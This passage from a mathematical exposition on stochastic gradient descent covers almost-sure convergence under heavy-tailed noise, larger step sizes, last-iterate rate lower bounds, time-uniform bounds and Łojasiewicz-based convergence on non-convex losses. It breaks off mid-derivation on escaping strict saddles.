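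Nguegnang and colleagues describe the problem without the penalty as still open. The obstacle is showing that the weights stay bounded. For two scalar weights and the loss $\frac12(1 - w_1w_2)^2$, the minimisers form the unbounded curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, so convergence of the loss to zero does not imply that the weights stay bounded.

### Comparison with the Robbins-Siegmund proof

The table compares the two proofs for SGD on a loss that need not be convex.

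| | Robbins-Siegmund | ODE method |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Lipschitz everywhere | Lipschitz on bounded sets |
| Iterates | no assumption | bounded, by assumption or separate proof |
| Noise | mean zero given the past, variance limited by the loss | accumulated noise vanishes over windows of fixed length |
| Critical values | no assumption | must not fill an interval |
| Result | loss converges, gradient tends to zero | the same, for runs that stay bounded |

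On a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz everywhere, the Robbins-Siegmund proof gives the same conclusion under weaker assumptions, along with explicit bounds on the sum of the decreases. The ODE method, however, also applies to recursions that do not descend any function, such as the neural-network learning rules that motivated Benaïm, and can prove convergence to a cycle. It handles noise that is correlated over time, as in Ljung's control problems, provided the correlations fade quickly enough. It also allows larger steps.

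Like the Robbins-Siegmund theorem, the ODE method gives no rate of convergence. The window estimate explicitly bounds the distance from the run to the flow, but the flow may take arbitrarily long to reach a critical point.

### The flow line from the starting point

The definition of an asymptotic pseudotrajectory does not imply that an SGD run ends where the gradient flow from $\theta_1$ ends. It compares the run with a flow restarted at each time $t$ from the run's current position, and it requires the two to be close only for large $t$.

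Early steps can move the run off the flow line it started on. For example, the loss $\frac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and 1 and a maximum at 0, and the flow from 0.01 ends at 1. If a run starts at 0.01 with a first step size of 0.1, and the first noise term is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, then after one step the run is at $-0.089$ or 0.111. If the later noise is small, half of the runs end at $-1$ and half at 1, and all of them are asymptotic pseudotrajectories of the flow.

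Errors that shrink to zero over windows of fixed length can also add up without limit. On a flat loss, the flow never moves. The path $X(t) = \sin(\ln(1+t))$ is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of this flow, because its speed is at most $1/(1+t)$ and it moves by at most $T/(1+t)$ in a window of length $T$. Yet it swings between $-1$ and 1 forever. Benaïm constructs a stochastic recursion that behaves similarly, although its ODE is not a gradient flow. Solutions of this ODE that start between radius 1 and radius 2 in the plane circle the origin at constant radius, and those that start outside this band move towards it. The noise acts only on the radius. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the radius converges and the run settles on one circle, which depends partly on the noise. With larger steps, such as $n^{-0.4}$, the radius wanders forever and the limit set is the entire band, which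 is not the limit set of any solution of the ODE.

Benaïm also proves that a run merges with a single flow line if the steps shrink fast enough, though this need not be the flow line that starts at $\theta_1$. For SGD on a smooth loss with finitely many critical points, steps $c/n$ and a run that stays bounded, the condition is $ch < \frac12$, where $h$ is the largest curvature at any critical point. The theorem also requires that the flow lead inward from far away.

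For the quadratic loss, the iterate is $P_n\bigl(\theta_1 - \sum_{k\le n}\gamma_k\xi_k/P_k\bigr)$, where $P_n$ is the factor by which $n$ noise-free steps shrink the error. If $ch < \frac12$, the sum converges almost surely to a random number $R$, so the run approaches the noise-free run started from $\theta_1 - R$ rather than $\theta_1$. In the three-number example with steps $0.2/k$, $R$ has a standard deviation of about 0.8, and the first two draws contribute more than half of its variance.

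If the flow line is exponentially stable, meaning that neighbouring flow lines converge to it exponentially fast, the run is likely to stay close to it when the comparison starts late. Ljung compares the run after step $n_0$ with the flow line from $\theta_{n_0}$ at checkpoints spaced out in algorithmic time. For any $r \ge 1$ and small enough $\varepsilon$, the probability that the two are ever more than $\varepsilon$ apart at a checkpoint is at most a constant times $\sum_{j\ge n_0}\gamma_j^r$, where the constant depends on $\varepsilon$ and $r$ but not on $n_0$. With steps $1/n$ and $r = 2$, the sum is about $1/n_0$, so starting the comparison ten times later makes the bound about ten times smaller.

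## Larger steps, heavier noise and the speed of convergence

Both standard proofs assume that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, and use this to show that the accumulated noise $\sum_k\gamma_k\xi_k$ converges. Neither proof shows that SGD would fail without this condition. Steps of $1/\sqrt n$ just miss it, and practitioners often choose them because they give a nearly optimal expected error. Whether a run converges with such steps depends on how often the noise takes extreme values.

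### The trade-off between step size and noise

The $p$-th moment of the noise is $\mathbb E\|\xi_n\|^p$. If it is at most $A$, the chance that $\|\xi_n\|$ exceeds $x$ is at most $A/x^p$, so large values are rarer when the moment is finite for a larger $p$. Finite variance is the case $p = 2$. Heavy-tailed noise may have a finite moment only for some $p$ below 2, and its variance is then infinite.

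Nguyen and colleagues assume that $\mathbb E[\|\xi_n\|^p \mid \mathcal F_n] \le A + B\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|^p$ for some $p > 1$. They also assume a negative drift: the average step lowers some smooth function, comparable to the squared distance from the solution, at a rate proportional to the function's current value. A strongly convex loss with a Lipschitz gradient meets this condition, with $f - f^*$ as the function. SGD with non-increasing steps then converges almost surely to the minimiser if

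$$\sum_n\gamma_n = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n\gamma_n^p < \infty.$$

For $p = 2$ these are the Robbins-Monro conditions. Steps $n^{-a}$ satisfy them for $1/p < a \le 1$. So $a$ must exceed 2/3 if $p = 1.5$, 1/2 if the noise has finite variance ($p = 2$), and only 1/4 if its fourth moment is finite ($p = 4$).

For $p \le 2$, the proof is the Robbins-Siegmund argument with $V_n = \|\theta_n-\theta^*\|^p$ in place of the squared distance. Any vectors $v \ne 0$ and $u$ satisfy

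$$\|v+u\|^p \le \|v\|^p + p\,\frac{v\cdot u}{\|v\|^{2-p}} + 2^{2-p}\|u\|^p.$$

Put $v = \theta_n-\theta^*$ and $u = -\gamma_ng_n$ and average over the $n$-th draw. On a strongly convex loss the middle term becomes at most $-p\mu\gamma_nV_n$, and the last term is of order $\gamma_n^p(1+V_n)$. Hence, for some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1}\mid\mathcal F_n] \le (1+C\gamma_n^p)V_n - p\mu\gamma_nV_n + C\gamma_n^p.$$

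The errors have a finite sum because the $p$-th powers of the steps do. The steps themselves have an infinite sum, so the limit of $V_n$ must be zero, as it was for $p = 2$.

### Shocks that never stop

Nothing better is possible with steps $n^{-a}$ if we know only that the noise has a finite $p$-th moment. Nguyen and colleagues prove this with the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ and noise that is usually zero but occasionally very large. In a version with simplified constants, the noise at step $n$ is $n^a$ or $-n^a$, each with probability $\frac12n^{-ap}$, and otherwise 0. Its mean is zero, and its $p$-th moment is $n^{ap}\cdot n^{-ap} = 1$ at every step. Whenever the noise is nonzero, its product with the step size is $\pm1$, however late in the run this happens.

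By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of the events occur. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many occur. The shock probabilities $n^{-ap}$ have an infinite sum exactly when $a \le 1/p$. In that case almost every run receives infinitely many pushes of size 1. Such a run cannot converge, because the distance between successive iterates of a convergent run tends to 0.

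With $p = 2$ and $a = \frac12$, a shock has probability $1/n$, like the spikes in the earlier example of convergence in expectation without almost-sure convergence. The mean-square error still tends to zero, because the effect of a shock fades within about $\sqrt n$ steps. So if we know only that the noise has bounded variance, steps of the form $n^{-a}$ must have a finite sum of squares to guarantee almost-sure convergence.

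Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a two-dimensional recursion with $p = 1.6$, for which the boundary is $a = 0.625$. The iterates kept making large excursions when the exponent was at or below the boundary, but not when it was above.

The distribution of this noise changes from step to step. If every draw came from one distribution with a finite $p$-th moment, the probabilities that $|\xi_n| > n^{1/p}$ would have a finite sum, so the construction would fail at exactly $a = 1/p$. The strong law of large numbers is the case $p = a = 1$, where the iterates do converge. Nguyen and colleagues leave the general boundary case open.

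### More than two moments

For $p > 2$, applying the Robbins-Siegmund theorem to the $p$-th power of the distance gives a weaker result than the trade-off above. Take $p = 4$ and the loss $\frac12\theta^2$. The expansion of $\theta_{n+1}^4$ contains the term $6\gamma_n^2\theta_n^2\xi_n^2$, which does not average to zero. The contraction can absorb part of it, because

$$\gamma_n^2\theta_n^2 \le \varepsilon\gamma_n\theta_n^4 + \frac{\gamma_n^3}{4\varepsilon},$$

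but an error of order $\gamma_n^3$ remains. The cubes of the steps must then have a finite sum, which requires $a > \frac13$ instead of $a > \frac14$.

The ODE method, which needs the noise to vanish only over windows of fixed algorithmic time $T$, leads to the same exponent. Late in the run, the squared steps in such a window sum to about $\gamma_nT$. If the noise has $q \ge 2$ finite moments, the chance that the accumulated noise exceeds a given level in the window is at most of order $\gamma_n^{q/2}$. A window contains about $T/\gamma_n$ steps, so summing these chances over all windows amounts to summing $\gamma_n^{1+q/2}$ over all steps. Benaïm's condition is that this sum is finite, which makes the noise over windows vanish almost surely. With four moments, the sum is again that of the cubed steps. For the sum to be $\sum\gamma_n^p$, the noise needs $2p-2$ moments, as earlier theorems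 for $p > 2$ assumed.

Nguyen and colleagues need only $p$ moments because they clip the distance to the minimiser. Let $u_n$ be that distance and fix $D > 0$. The clipped distance $z_n$ is 0 when $u_n \le D$, $u_n - D$ when $D < u_n < 2D$, and $D$ when $u_n \ge 2D$.

- If $u_n \ge 2D$, then $z_n$ already has its largest value and cannot grow.
- If $D \le u_n < 2D$, the gradient lowers $u_n$ by an average amount of order $\gamma_n$. This outweighs the troublesome noise term unless $z_n$ is itself at most of order $\gamma_n$, and then the term is at most of order $\gamma_n^p$.
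- If $u_n < D$, then $z_n = 0$, and a jump out of this region raises $z_n^p$ by at most order $\gamma_n^p$ on average.

So $\mathbb E[z_{n+1}^p\mid\mathcal F_n] \le z_n^p + C\gamma_n^p$ in every case. By the Robbins-Siegmund theorem, $z_n$ converges almost surely. Its limit is zero because the mean-square distance to the minimiser tends to zero. Since $D$ can be arbitrarily small, the run converges to the minimiser.

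Guarantees are weaker for convex losses that are not strongly convex. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the set of minimisers is bounded and the gradient is Lipschitz, the distance to this set tends to zero under the same step-size conditions. For $p > 2$, the moment bound must also not grow with the distance, and they construct a recursion in the plane that fails to converge without this restriction. If the noise is perpendicular to the displacement from the solution and has the same length, a step with no gradient term multiplies the squared distance by $1+\gamma_n^2$. The product of these factors is infinite when the squared steps have an infinite sum, so a gradient whose pull weakens far from the solution may not compensate.

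### Light tails and the boundary at 1/log n

If every moment of the noise is finite, any exponent $0 < a \le 1$ gives almost-sure convergence under the negative-drift condition. In the three-number example, the noise never exceeds 3 in size, so SGD converges to the data mean even with steps of $n^{-0.1}$, though slowly. Lauand and Meyn (2024), in *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation*, prove convergence for all exponents between 0 and 1 when the noise has memory, under strong assumptions that also make every moment finite.

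Steps can shrink more slowly than every power of $n$, but there is a limit. On the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and with slowly decreasing steps, $\theta_n$ is approximately Gaussian with variance $\gamma_n\sigma^2/2$. The chance that it is farther than $\varepsilon$ from the minimum is then roughly

$$e^{-\varepsilon^2/(\gamma_n\sigma^2)}.$$

For $\gamma_n = c/\ln n$ this equals $n^{-\varepsilon^2/(c\sigma^2)}$, which has a finite sum if $\varepsilon > \sigma\sqrt c$ and an infinite sum if $\varepsilon < \sigma\sqrt c$. Nearby iterates are dependent, but they become nearly independent after order $\ln n$ steps, so the dependence does not change the threshold. Almost every run therefore keeps returning to distances close to $\sigma\sqrt c$. With $\sigma = 1$ and steps $0.04/\ln n$, that distance is 0.2.

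If $\gamma_n\ln n \to 0$, the probabilities have a finite sum for every $\varepsilon$, and the run converges. For noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian, Benaïm's corresponding condition for the ODE method is that $\sum_n e^{-c/\gamma_n}$ is finite for every $c > 0$. This holds for steps of $1/(\ln n)^2$ but not for steps of $1/\ln n$.

### Losses that are not convex

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the relaxed condition to losses that may have many critical points. The step sizes must be non-increasing, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of $p$-th powers for some $p > 2$. The step size $1/\sqrt t$ meets this condition with any $p > 2$.

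They assume that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient and as many derivatives as there are parameters, tends to infinity in every direction, and stays below some fixed level wherever the gradient is small. The mean square of the gradient estimate may grow like the squared norm of the true gradient. The estimate's $p$-th moment needs to be bounded only where the loss is below that fixed level. Under these assumptions the loss converges almost surely to a critical value. If the moment of order $2p-2$ is also bounded wherever the loss is close to a critical value, the gradient tends to zero almost surely and in mean square.

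The proof counts up-crossings, the stretches of a run in which the loss climbs from below some level $h_1$ to above a higher level $h_2$. A bounded sequence that does not converge must up-cross some interval infinitely often. By Sard's theorem, every interval contains a smaller one, $[h_1,h_2]$, that is free of critical values, and while the loss is in that smaller interval the gradient norm stays above some $\delta > 0$. An up-crossing therefore requires the noise to raise the loss by $h_2-h_1$ despite the gradient steps, which lower it.

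Jin and colleagues split the run at stopping times, which are random times whose occurrence can be recognised from the run so far, such as the first step at which the loss reaches $h_1$. They show that the expected number of up-crossings is at most a constant plus a multiple of the expected sum of $\gamma_t^2\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2$ over the crossing stretches. The gradient is bounded there, so this sum would immediately be finite under the Robbins-Monro conditions.

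For larger steps, the proof compares neighbouring bands of loss values. The expected sum of $\gamma_t^m\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2$ over stretches in one band is at most a constant plus a multiple of the expected sum of $\gamma_t^{m+1}\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2$ over stretches in the band just below. Moving down one band therefore raises the power of the step size by one. With $1/\sqrt t$ steps and three finite moments, moving down two bands replaces $\sum\gamma_t$ with $\sum\gamma_t^3 = \sum t^{-3/2} \approx 2.6$. The expected number of up-crossings is therefore finite, and the loss converges. Its limit is a critical value because the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero along the trajectory.

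Mertikopoulos and colleagues had proved a similar theorem in 2020, but they required a bounded gradient, which excludes the squared loss of linear regression. They also required a bound on the moment of order $2p-2$ everywhere. The assumptions of Jin and colleagues still exclude logistic regression on separable data, because its loss does not tend to infinity in every direction.

### How fast the last iterate converges

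Larger steps are attractive if they speed up convergence. Convergence has almost-sure rate $\rho_k$ if the error $\Delta_k = f(\theta_k) - f^*$ divided by $\rho_k$ tends to zero in almost every run. Liu and Yuan (2024) derive such rates in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates Analysis and Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* by applying the Robbins-Siegmund theorem to the error multiplied by a growing factor $r_k$.

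For a convex loss with a Lipschitz gradient and noise of bounded variance, the expected error rises by at most $C\gamma_k^2$ in a late step, so

$$\mathbb E[r_{k+1}\Delta_{k+1}\mid\mathcal F_k] \le r_k\Delta_k + (r_{k+1}-r_k)\Delta_k + C\,r_{k+1}\gamma_k^2.$$

The proof for many minimisers showed that $\sum_k\gamma_k\Delta_k$ is finite, so the middle term has a finite sum if $r_{k+1}-r_k$ is at most a constant multiple of $\gamma_k$. For steps $k^{-a}$, this allows $r_k$ to grow like $k^{1-a}$. The last term has a finite sum if $r_k$ grows more slowly than $k^{2a-1}$. Both exponents equal $\frac13$ when $a = \frac23$, and Liu and Yuan obtain the rate $k^{-1/3+\beta}$ for every $\beta > 0$. For a strongly convex loss, the same method gives rates arbitrarily close to $1/k$.

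The rate is slower when the gradient is less smooth. Hudiani (2025), in *Convergence Rate for the Last Iterate of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes*, studies gradients that satisfy $\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|^s$ with $0 < s \le 1$. With the best choice of $a$, the rate is arbitrarily close to $k^{-s/(2+s)}$, which is $k^{-1/5}$ for $s = \frac12$.

Weiming Ou, Andrea Paudice and Xiao Wang showed in November 2026, in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*, that the exponent $\frac13$ cannot be improved. They construct a convex loss on the plane with a Lipschitz gradient, and noise of finite variance, for which no bounded step sizes give a rate better than $k^{-1/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors. This holds even if the steps are random and depend on earlier gradients. The theorem generally does not cover gradient clipping, because the effective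 step then also depends on the current gradient.

The best exponent is $\frac14$ if the parameters must stay in a given set and the gradient is not zero at any minimiser in the set. It is the same for convex losses with kinks. Ou and colleagues match all these lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, with step sizes fixed in advance. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many steps at rate $k^{-1/3}$ and 10,000 times as many at rate $k^{-1/4}$.

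Both exponents come from a trade-off between two coordinates that share one step size. The loss flattens along one coordinate, so with step sizes $k^{-a}$ the error left there after $k$ steps is roughly one over the algorithmic time, or $k^{a-1}$. Noise acts on the other coordinate, and noise of finite variance can produce a shock of size about $\sqrt k$ once in every $k$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, which moves the iterate by about $k^{1/2-a}$.

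At a minimiser where the gradient is zero, the loss can rise quadratically, so the shock causes an error of order $k^{1-2a}$. This equals $k^{a-1}$ when $a = \frac23$, where both are $k^{-1/3}$. At a boundary minimiser with a non-zero gradient, the loss rises linearly, so the error is of order $k^{1/2-a}$. This equals $k^{a-1}$ when $a = \frac34$, where both are $k^{-1/4}$.

The full proof needs shocks that recur forever but have finite variance. Ou and colleagues spread the variance over widely separated scales, which introduces the logarithmic factors. For any step sizes, if the conditional probabilities of harmful shocks have a finite sum, the steps are too small for the flat coordinate. If the sum is infinite, harmful shocks recur by the Borel-Cantelli lemma.

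### The error of one run and the average over runs

Bounds in expectation look much better than this. Ou and colleagues cite a bound of order $(\ln k)/\sqrt k$ on the expected error of the last iterate when the noise has bounded variance. The difference arises because shocks are rare and their effects are brief. Suppose the steps are $1/\sqrt k$ and the loss is quadratic along the noisy coordinate. Between steps $k$ and $2k$, about one shock may move a run by a distance of order 1, and the run recovers in about $\sqrt k$ steps. At any fixed step in this period, only about $1/\sqrt k$ of runs are still recovering, so the expected error is of order $1/\sqrt k$. But nearly every run has an error of order 1 infinitely often.

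Averaging the iterates also suppresses the shocks, since $\sqrt k$ bad iterates among $k$ change the average by only about $1/\sqrt k$. Sebbouh, Gower and Defazio proved that a suitable weighted average converges almost surely at rate $k^{-1/2+\beta}$ for every $\beta > 0$. In expectation, by contrast, the last iterate's error is larger than the average's by only logarithmic factors. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, prove that $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ is the best rate at every $T$ for convex Lipschitz losses if the schedule does not depend on the number of steps $T$. Their lower bound holds even without noise.

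If the noise has light tails, the convergence rate of a single run also matches the average rate over runs up to logarithmic factors. A bound that fails with probability $\delta$ then typically depends on $\delta$ only through a power of $\ln(1/\delta)$. Setting $\delta = 1/k^2$ at step $k$ makes the failure probabilities summable, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma the bounds almost surely hold at all but finitely many steps, which gives an almost-sure rate.

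### Bounds that hold at every step at once

A bound that holds with probability 95% at step 10,000 does not apply to a user who stops when the loss looks low, because the stopping step then depends on the data. Such a user needs a single event of probability 95% on which the bound holds at every step. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, determine which bounds of this kind exist for convex losses with a Lipschitz gradient and light-tailed noise. An error bound proportional to $h(n)/\sqrt n$, where $h$ eventually never decreases and grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, is possible for all such losses with one schedule exactly when the series

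$$\frac{1}{h(2)^2} + \frac{1}{h(4)^2} + \frac{1}{h(8)^2} + \cdots$$

has a finite sum. The choice $h(n) = (\ln n)^{0.51}$ passes this test and $h(n) = (\ln n)^{0.5}$ fails it.

The sum of squared steps matters again here, even if the noise is Gaussian. Li and colleagues keep the step size constant for $2^j$ steps, at a value proportional to $1/(2^{j/2}h(2^j))$, so this block adds a multiple of $1/h(2^j)^2$ to the sum of squares. Their condition is exactly that this sum is finite. A strongly convex loss pulls the iterates back after every disturbance, but the theorem must also cover losses so flat near the minimum that almost nothing opposes the noise. The lower bound uses one-dimensional losses of this kind, which are as flat as a fourth power.

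An almost-sure rate is less informative about a particular run, because the constant and the step after which the rate applies both depend on the run. The rate describes only the limit, so it would stay the same even if the first billion steps were so small that the parameters hardly moved. It therefore cannot show that the initialisation has stopped affecting a given run by any given step.

The rates for convex losses also apply only to the loss, not to the position of the iterates. On the earlier loss with a line of minimisers, runs from $(0,0)$ and $(3,1)$ both reduce the error to zero but end about 1.4 apart.

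For strongly convex losses, a bound that holds at every step does limit the influence of the starting point. Chen, Feng and Wang (2025), in *Revisit Stochastic Gradient Descent for Strongly Convex Objectives*, prove that, with probability above $1-\beta$, the error is at most of order $(\ln\ln k + \ln(1/\beta))/k$ at every step $k$ simultaneously, and that this order is the best possible. A small error on such a loss means that the parameters are close to the minimiser, so two runs that both satisfy the bound are close to each other from a step that can be calculated in advance, given the constants of the problem.

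*Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) gives a stopping rule for convex losses that requires neither strong convexity nor a Lipschitz gradient. The rule computes an upper bound on the error of a weighted average of the iterates, using quantities observable during the run, and stops when this bound falls below a chosen tolerance. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the average then meets the tolerance. If the loss has many minimisers, a run from another initialisation can satisfy the same rule at a different point.

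## Where SGD ends when the loss is not convex

On a convex loss with many minimisers, two runs can both reach the lowest loss and still stop at different points. Without convexity, the end points can also differ in loss, and some critical points are saddles. Theorems about this case use the word "converges" for three different statements:

- the gradient tends to zero, $\nabla f(\theta_n) \to 0$;
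- the loss $f(\theta_n)$ tends to a limit;
- the parameters $\theta_n$ tend to a single point.

The last statement implies the other two. If $\theta_n$ has a limit, the loss converges by continuity, and the gradient at the limit must be zero, because otherwise the steps, whose sizes have an infinite sum, would carry the iterates away. The first two statements do not imply the last, and the two standard proofs establish only the first two in general. The summary of *On the almost sure convergence of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) states that the iterates converge with probability 1, but the paper's theorem shows only that they approach a connected set of critical points with equal loss. They could keep moving along that set forever.

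### Critical points that form no curve

The simplest way to obtain a single limit is to assume that the set of critical points contains no continuum along which the iterates could drift. Dereich and Kassing (2024), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes for Łojasiewicz-Landscapes*, prove that a bounded run converges to a point under this assumption, which holds if there are only countably many critical points.

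Suppose one coordinate of a bounded run kept swinging between two values $u_1 < u_2$. The coordinate would cross every value $u$ in between infinitely often, and because the steps tend to zero, it would come arbitrarily close to $u$. Since the run is bounded, it would then have a limit point with that coordinate equal to $u$. Every limit point is critical, so there would be a different critical point for each $u$ between $u_1$ and $u_2$, which contradicts the assumption.

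This theorem assumes little about the noise, only a bounded conditional moment of order $p$ with $1 < p \le 2$. If the gradient is also locally Lipschitz, step sizes with $\sum\gamma_n = \infty$ and $\sum\gamma_n^p < \infty$ are enough. Nguyen and colleagues use these conditions for strongly convex losses.

Neural networks rarely satisfy the assumption on the critical points. If a network multiplies two weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so each minimum with non-zero weights belongs to a curve of minima.

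### A descent that circles forever

On a curve of critical points, even gradient descent without noise may fail to settle, as in the earlier example of a spiral groove around a ring of minima. Haskell Curry described such a surface in 1944. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, use a "Mexican hat" function of this kind, for which Mahony (2004) gives the formula in slides under the same title. In polar coordinates $(r, \varphi)$,

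$$f(r,\varphi) = e^{-1/(1-r^2)}\left[1 - \frac{4r^4}{4r^4 + (1-r^2)^4}\,\sin\Bigl(\varphi - \frac{1}{1-r^2}\Bigr)\right] \quad (r<1),$$

and $f = 0$ for $r \ge 1$. The function has derivatives of every order, and its minimum value is 0. One solution of the gradient flow follows the spiral

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

As $r$ approaches 1, the angle grows without limit, so the parameters go round the circle forever even though the loss tends to its minimum and the gradient to zero.

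The path circles extremely slowly. Near the circle the angular speed is about $e^{-\varphi}$, so the angle $\varphi$ grows like the logarithm of time, and each turn multiplies the elapsed time by $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535. At $r = 0.99$ the path has made eight turns and the loss is about $10^{-22}$. No one would notice this failure to converge in a computation, but it rules out a general convergence theorem for smooth losses.

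### The Łojasiewicz inequality bounds the length of the path

The hat fails because its gradient is too small compared with the loss that remains. In the 1960s Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved an inequality that excludes this. A loss satisfies it at a critical point $x$ if there are constants $c > 0$ and $\frac12 \le \beta < 1$ such that

$$\|\nabla f(y)\| \ge c\,|f(y) - f(x)|^{\beta} \qquad\text{for all } y \text{ near } x.$$

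For $f = \frac12 h\theta^2$ the inequality holds at 0 with $\beta = \frac12$ and $c = \sqrt{2h}$. For $f = \theta^4$ it holds with $\beta = \frac34$ and $c = 4$. A flatter minimum needs a larger $\beta$. On the spiral in the hat, the gradient norm is about equal to the loss, so the inequality would need $\beta = 1$, which is excluded.

Now follow the gradient flow near $x$, and measure the loss from $f(x) = 0$. While the loss is positive,

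$$\frac{d}{dt} f^{1-\beta} = -(1-\beta)\,f^{-\beta}\,\|\nabla f\|^2 \le -c(1-\beta)\,\|\nabla f\|.$$

The speed of the flow is $\|\nabla f\|$, so integrating the right-hand side gives the distance travelled:

$$\text{length of the remaining path} \le \frac{f(\text{current point})^{1-\beta}}{c(1-\beta)}.$$

In both examples above, the bound equals $|\theta|$, the distance to the minimum. In general, suppose $x$ is a limit point of the flow. The flow then comes so close to $x$, with so little loss remaining, that by the bound it cannot leave the region where the inequality holds. The remaining path therefore has finite length, so the flow converges to $x$.

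Łojasiewicz proved that every real analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point, satisfies his inequality at each of its critical points. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, show that the stable points of the gradient flow of an analytic loss are exactly its local minima. If the loss is only infinitely differentiable, a local minimum can be unstable and a stable point may not be a local minimum. Absil and colleagues extend the convergence result to noise-free descent in discrete steps. If every step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient norm times the step length, the iterates converge to a point or go to infinity.

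### Adding the noise

The length argument does not apply directly to SGD. The noise makes the path infinitely long in general, since the lengths of the noise steps add up like the step sizes themselves. The noise steps largely cancel, however, and under the Robbins-Monro conditions their sum converges. The run therefore converges to a point if the contribution of the true gradients has finite length:

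$$\sum_n \gamma_n\|\nabla f(\theta_n)\| < \infty.$$

The Robbins-Siegmund theorem gives only $\sum_n\gamma_n\|\nabla f(\theta_n)\|^2 < \infty$, which is weaker than $\sum_n\gamma_n\|\nabla f(\theta_n)\| < \infty$. For example, with steps $1/n$ and gradient norms $1/\ln n$, the first sum is finite but the second is infinite.

Tadić, in *Convergence and Convergence Rate of Stochastic Gradient Search* (2009), proved that bounded SGD runs on analytic losses converge to a point, assuming the noise remaining after algorithmic time $t$ shrinks faster than $1/t$. With steps $n^{-a}$, algorithmic time grows like $n^{1-a}$ and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of order $n^{1/2-a}$, so the condition requires $a > \frac34$.

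Dereich and Kassing lower the threshold to $a > \frac23$, provided the noise has bounded conditional moments of some order $q \ge 2$ with $q > 1/(2a-1)$. Bounded conditional variance is enough if $a > \frac34$, but at $a = 0.7$ the condition requires a bounded conditional moment of order greater than 2.5.

Their proof fixes a critical level, meaning the value of the loss at some critical point. If the loss never drops clearly below that level, the inequality makes it fall towards the level fast enough that the sum above is finite. If the loss does drop clearly below it, the remaining noise is probably too weak to lift it back, and the run moves on to a lower level. Any bounded region contains only finitely many critical levels, so the run can move to a lower one only finitely many times.

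A rough calculation explains the threshold $\frac23$. In each step, the noise raises the loss by order $\gamma_n^2$, while the gradient lowers it by about $\gamma_n\|\nabla f\|^2$. These balance when the gradient norm is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$. The gradient steps then have total length of order $\sum\gamma_n^{3/2}$, which is finite exactly when $a > \frac23$. Dereich and Kassing cite a continuous-time model that corresponds to $a = \frac23$ and circles a sphere forever, so a smaller threshold is unlikely to hold in general.

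The theorem covers networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent or softplus, if the error function is analytic and the data are bounded. The training loss is then analytic, so every bounded run converges to a single critical point. A penalty on large weights can ensure that runs stay bounded. The theorem does not cover networks that use $\max(0,x)$, and it does not rule out convergence to a saddle.

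### How fast the loss falls

The exponent $\beta$ also determines a rate. Węgrzyn (2026), in *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions*, derived almost-sure rates for losses that satisfy the inequality everywhere, with the lowest value $f^*$ in place of $f(x)$. He takes steps $n^{-a}$ with $\frac12 < a < 1$ and noise of bounded variance, and assumes that the run stays in a fixed bounded region. For $\beta > \frac12$, the error $f(\theta_n) - f^*$ then falls faster than $n^{-s}$ for every

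$$s < \min\Bigl(2a-1,\ \frac{1-a}{2\beta-1}\Bigr).$$

The first term comes from the noise and the second from the gradient flow, whose loss falls like $t^{-1/(2\beta-1)}$ in algorithmic time $t$. For $\beta = \frac34$ the two terms are equal at $a = \frac34$, and the rate is close to $n^{-1/2}$. For $\beta = 1$, which Węgrzyn allows here, they are equal at $a = \frac23$, and the rate is close to $n^{-1/3}$. A convex loss satisfies the inequality with $\beta = 1$ on any bounded region, and Ou and colleagues proved that $\frac13$ is the best possible exponent for convex losses.

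Węgrzyn needs the bounded region because some earlier theorems assumed both a globally Lipschitz gradient and the global inequality with $\beta > \frac12$, and he shows that only constant functions satisfy both. A Lipschitz gradient implies $\|\nabla f\|^2 \le 2L(f-f^*)$, which together with the inequality bounds the loss from above. Some points then have loss close to its supremum and gradient close to zero, which contradicts the inequality unless the loss is constant.

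In Węgrzyn's simulations, with 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, SGD converged faster than the theorem guarantees. With $a = \frac34$ and $\beta = 1$, the mean error fell roughly like $n^{-0.53}$, while the bound gives almost $n^{-0.25}$. He asks whether the bound is sharp. We cannot tell from his test loss, because it is quadratic near its minimum and so also satisfies the inequality on bounded regions with $\beta = \frac12$, for which the bound is almost $n^{-0.5}$.

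If a loss satisfies the global inequality, all its critical points are global minimisers, so the rate does not cover runs that might end at a saddle or a poor local minimum.

### Why runs leave strict saddles

A strict saddle is a critical point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downward in some direction. (Mertikopoulos and colleagues count maxima with negative curvature too.) Near such a point, consider only the downward direction, with loss $-\frac12h\theta^2$ and $h > 0$. The recursion is

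$$\theta_{n+1} = (1+\gamma_nh)\,\theta_n - \gamma_n\xi_n,$$

and with $Q_n = \prod_{k\le n}(1+\gamma_kh)$ its solution is

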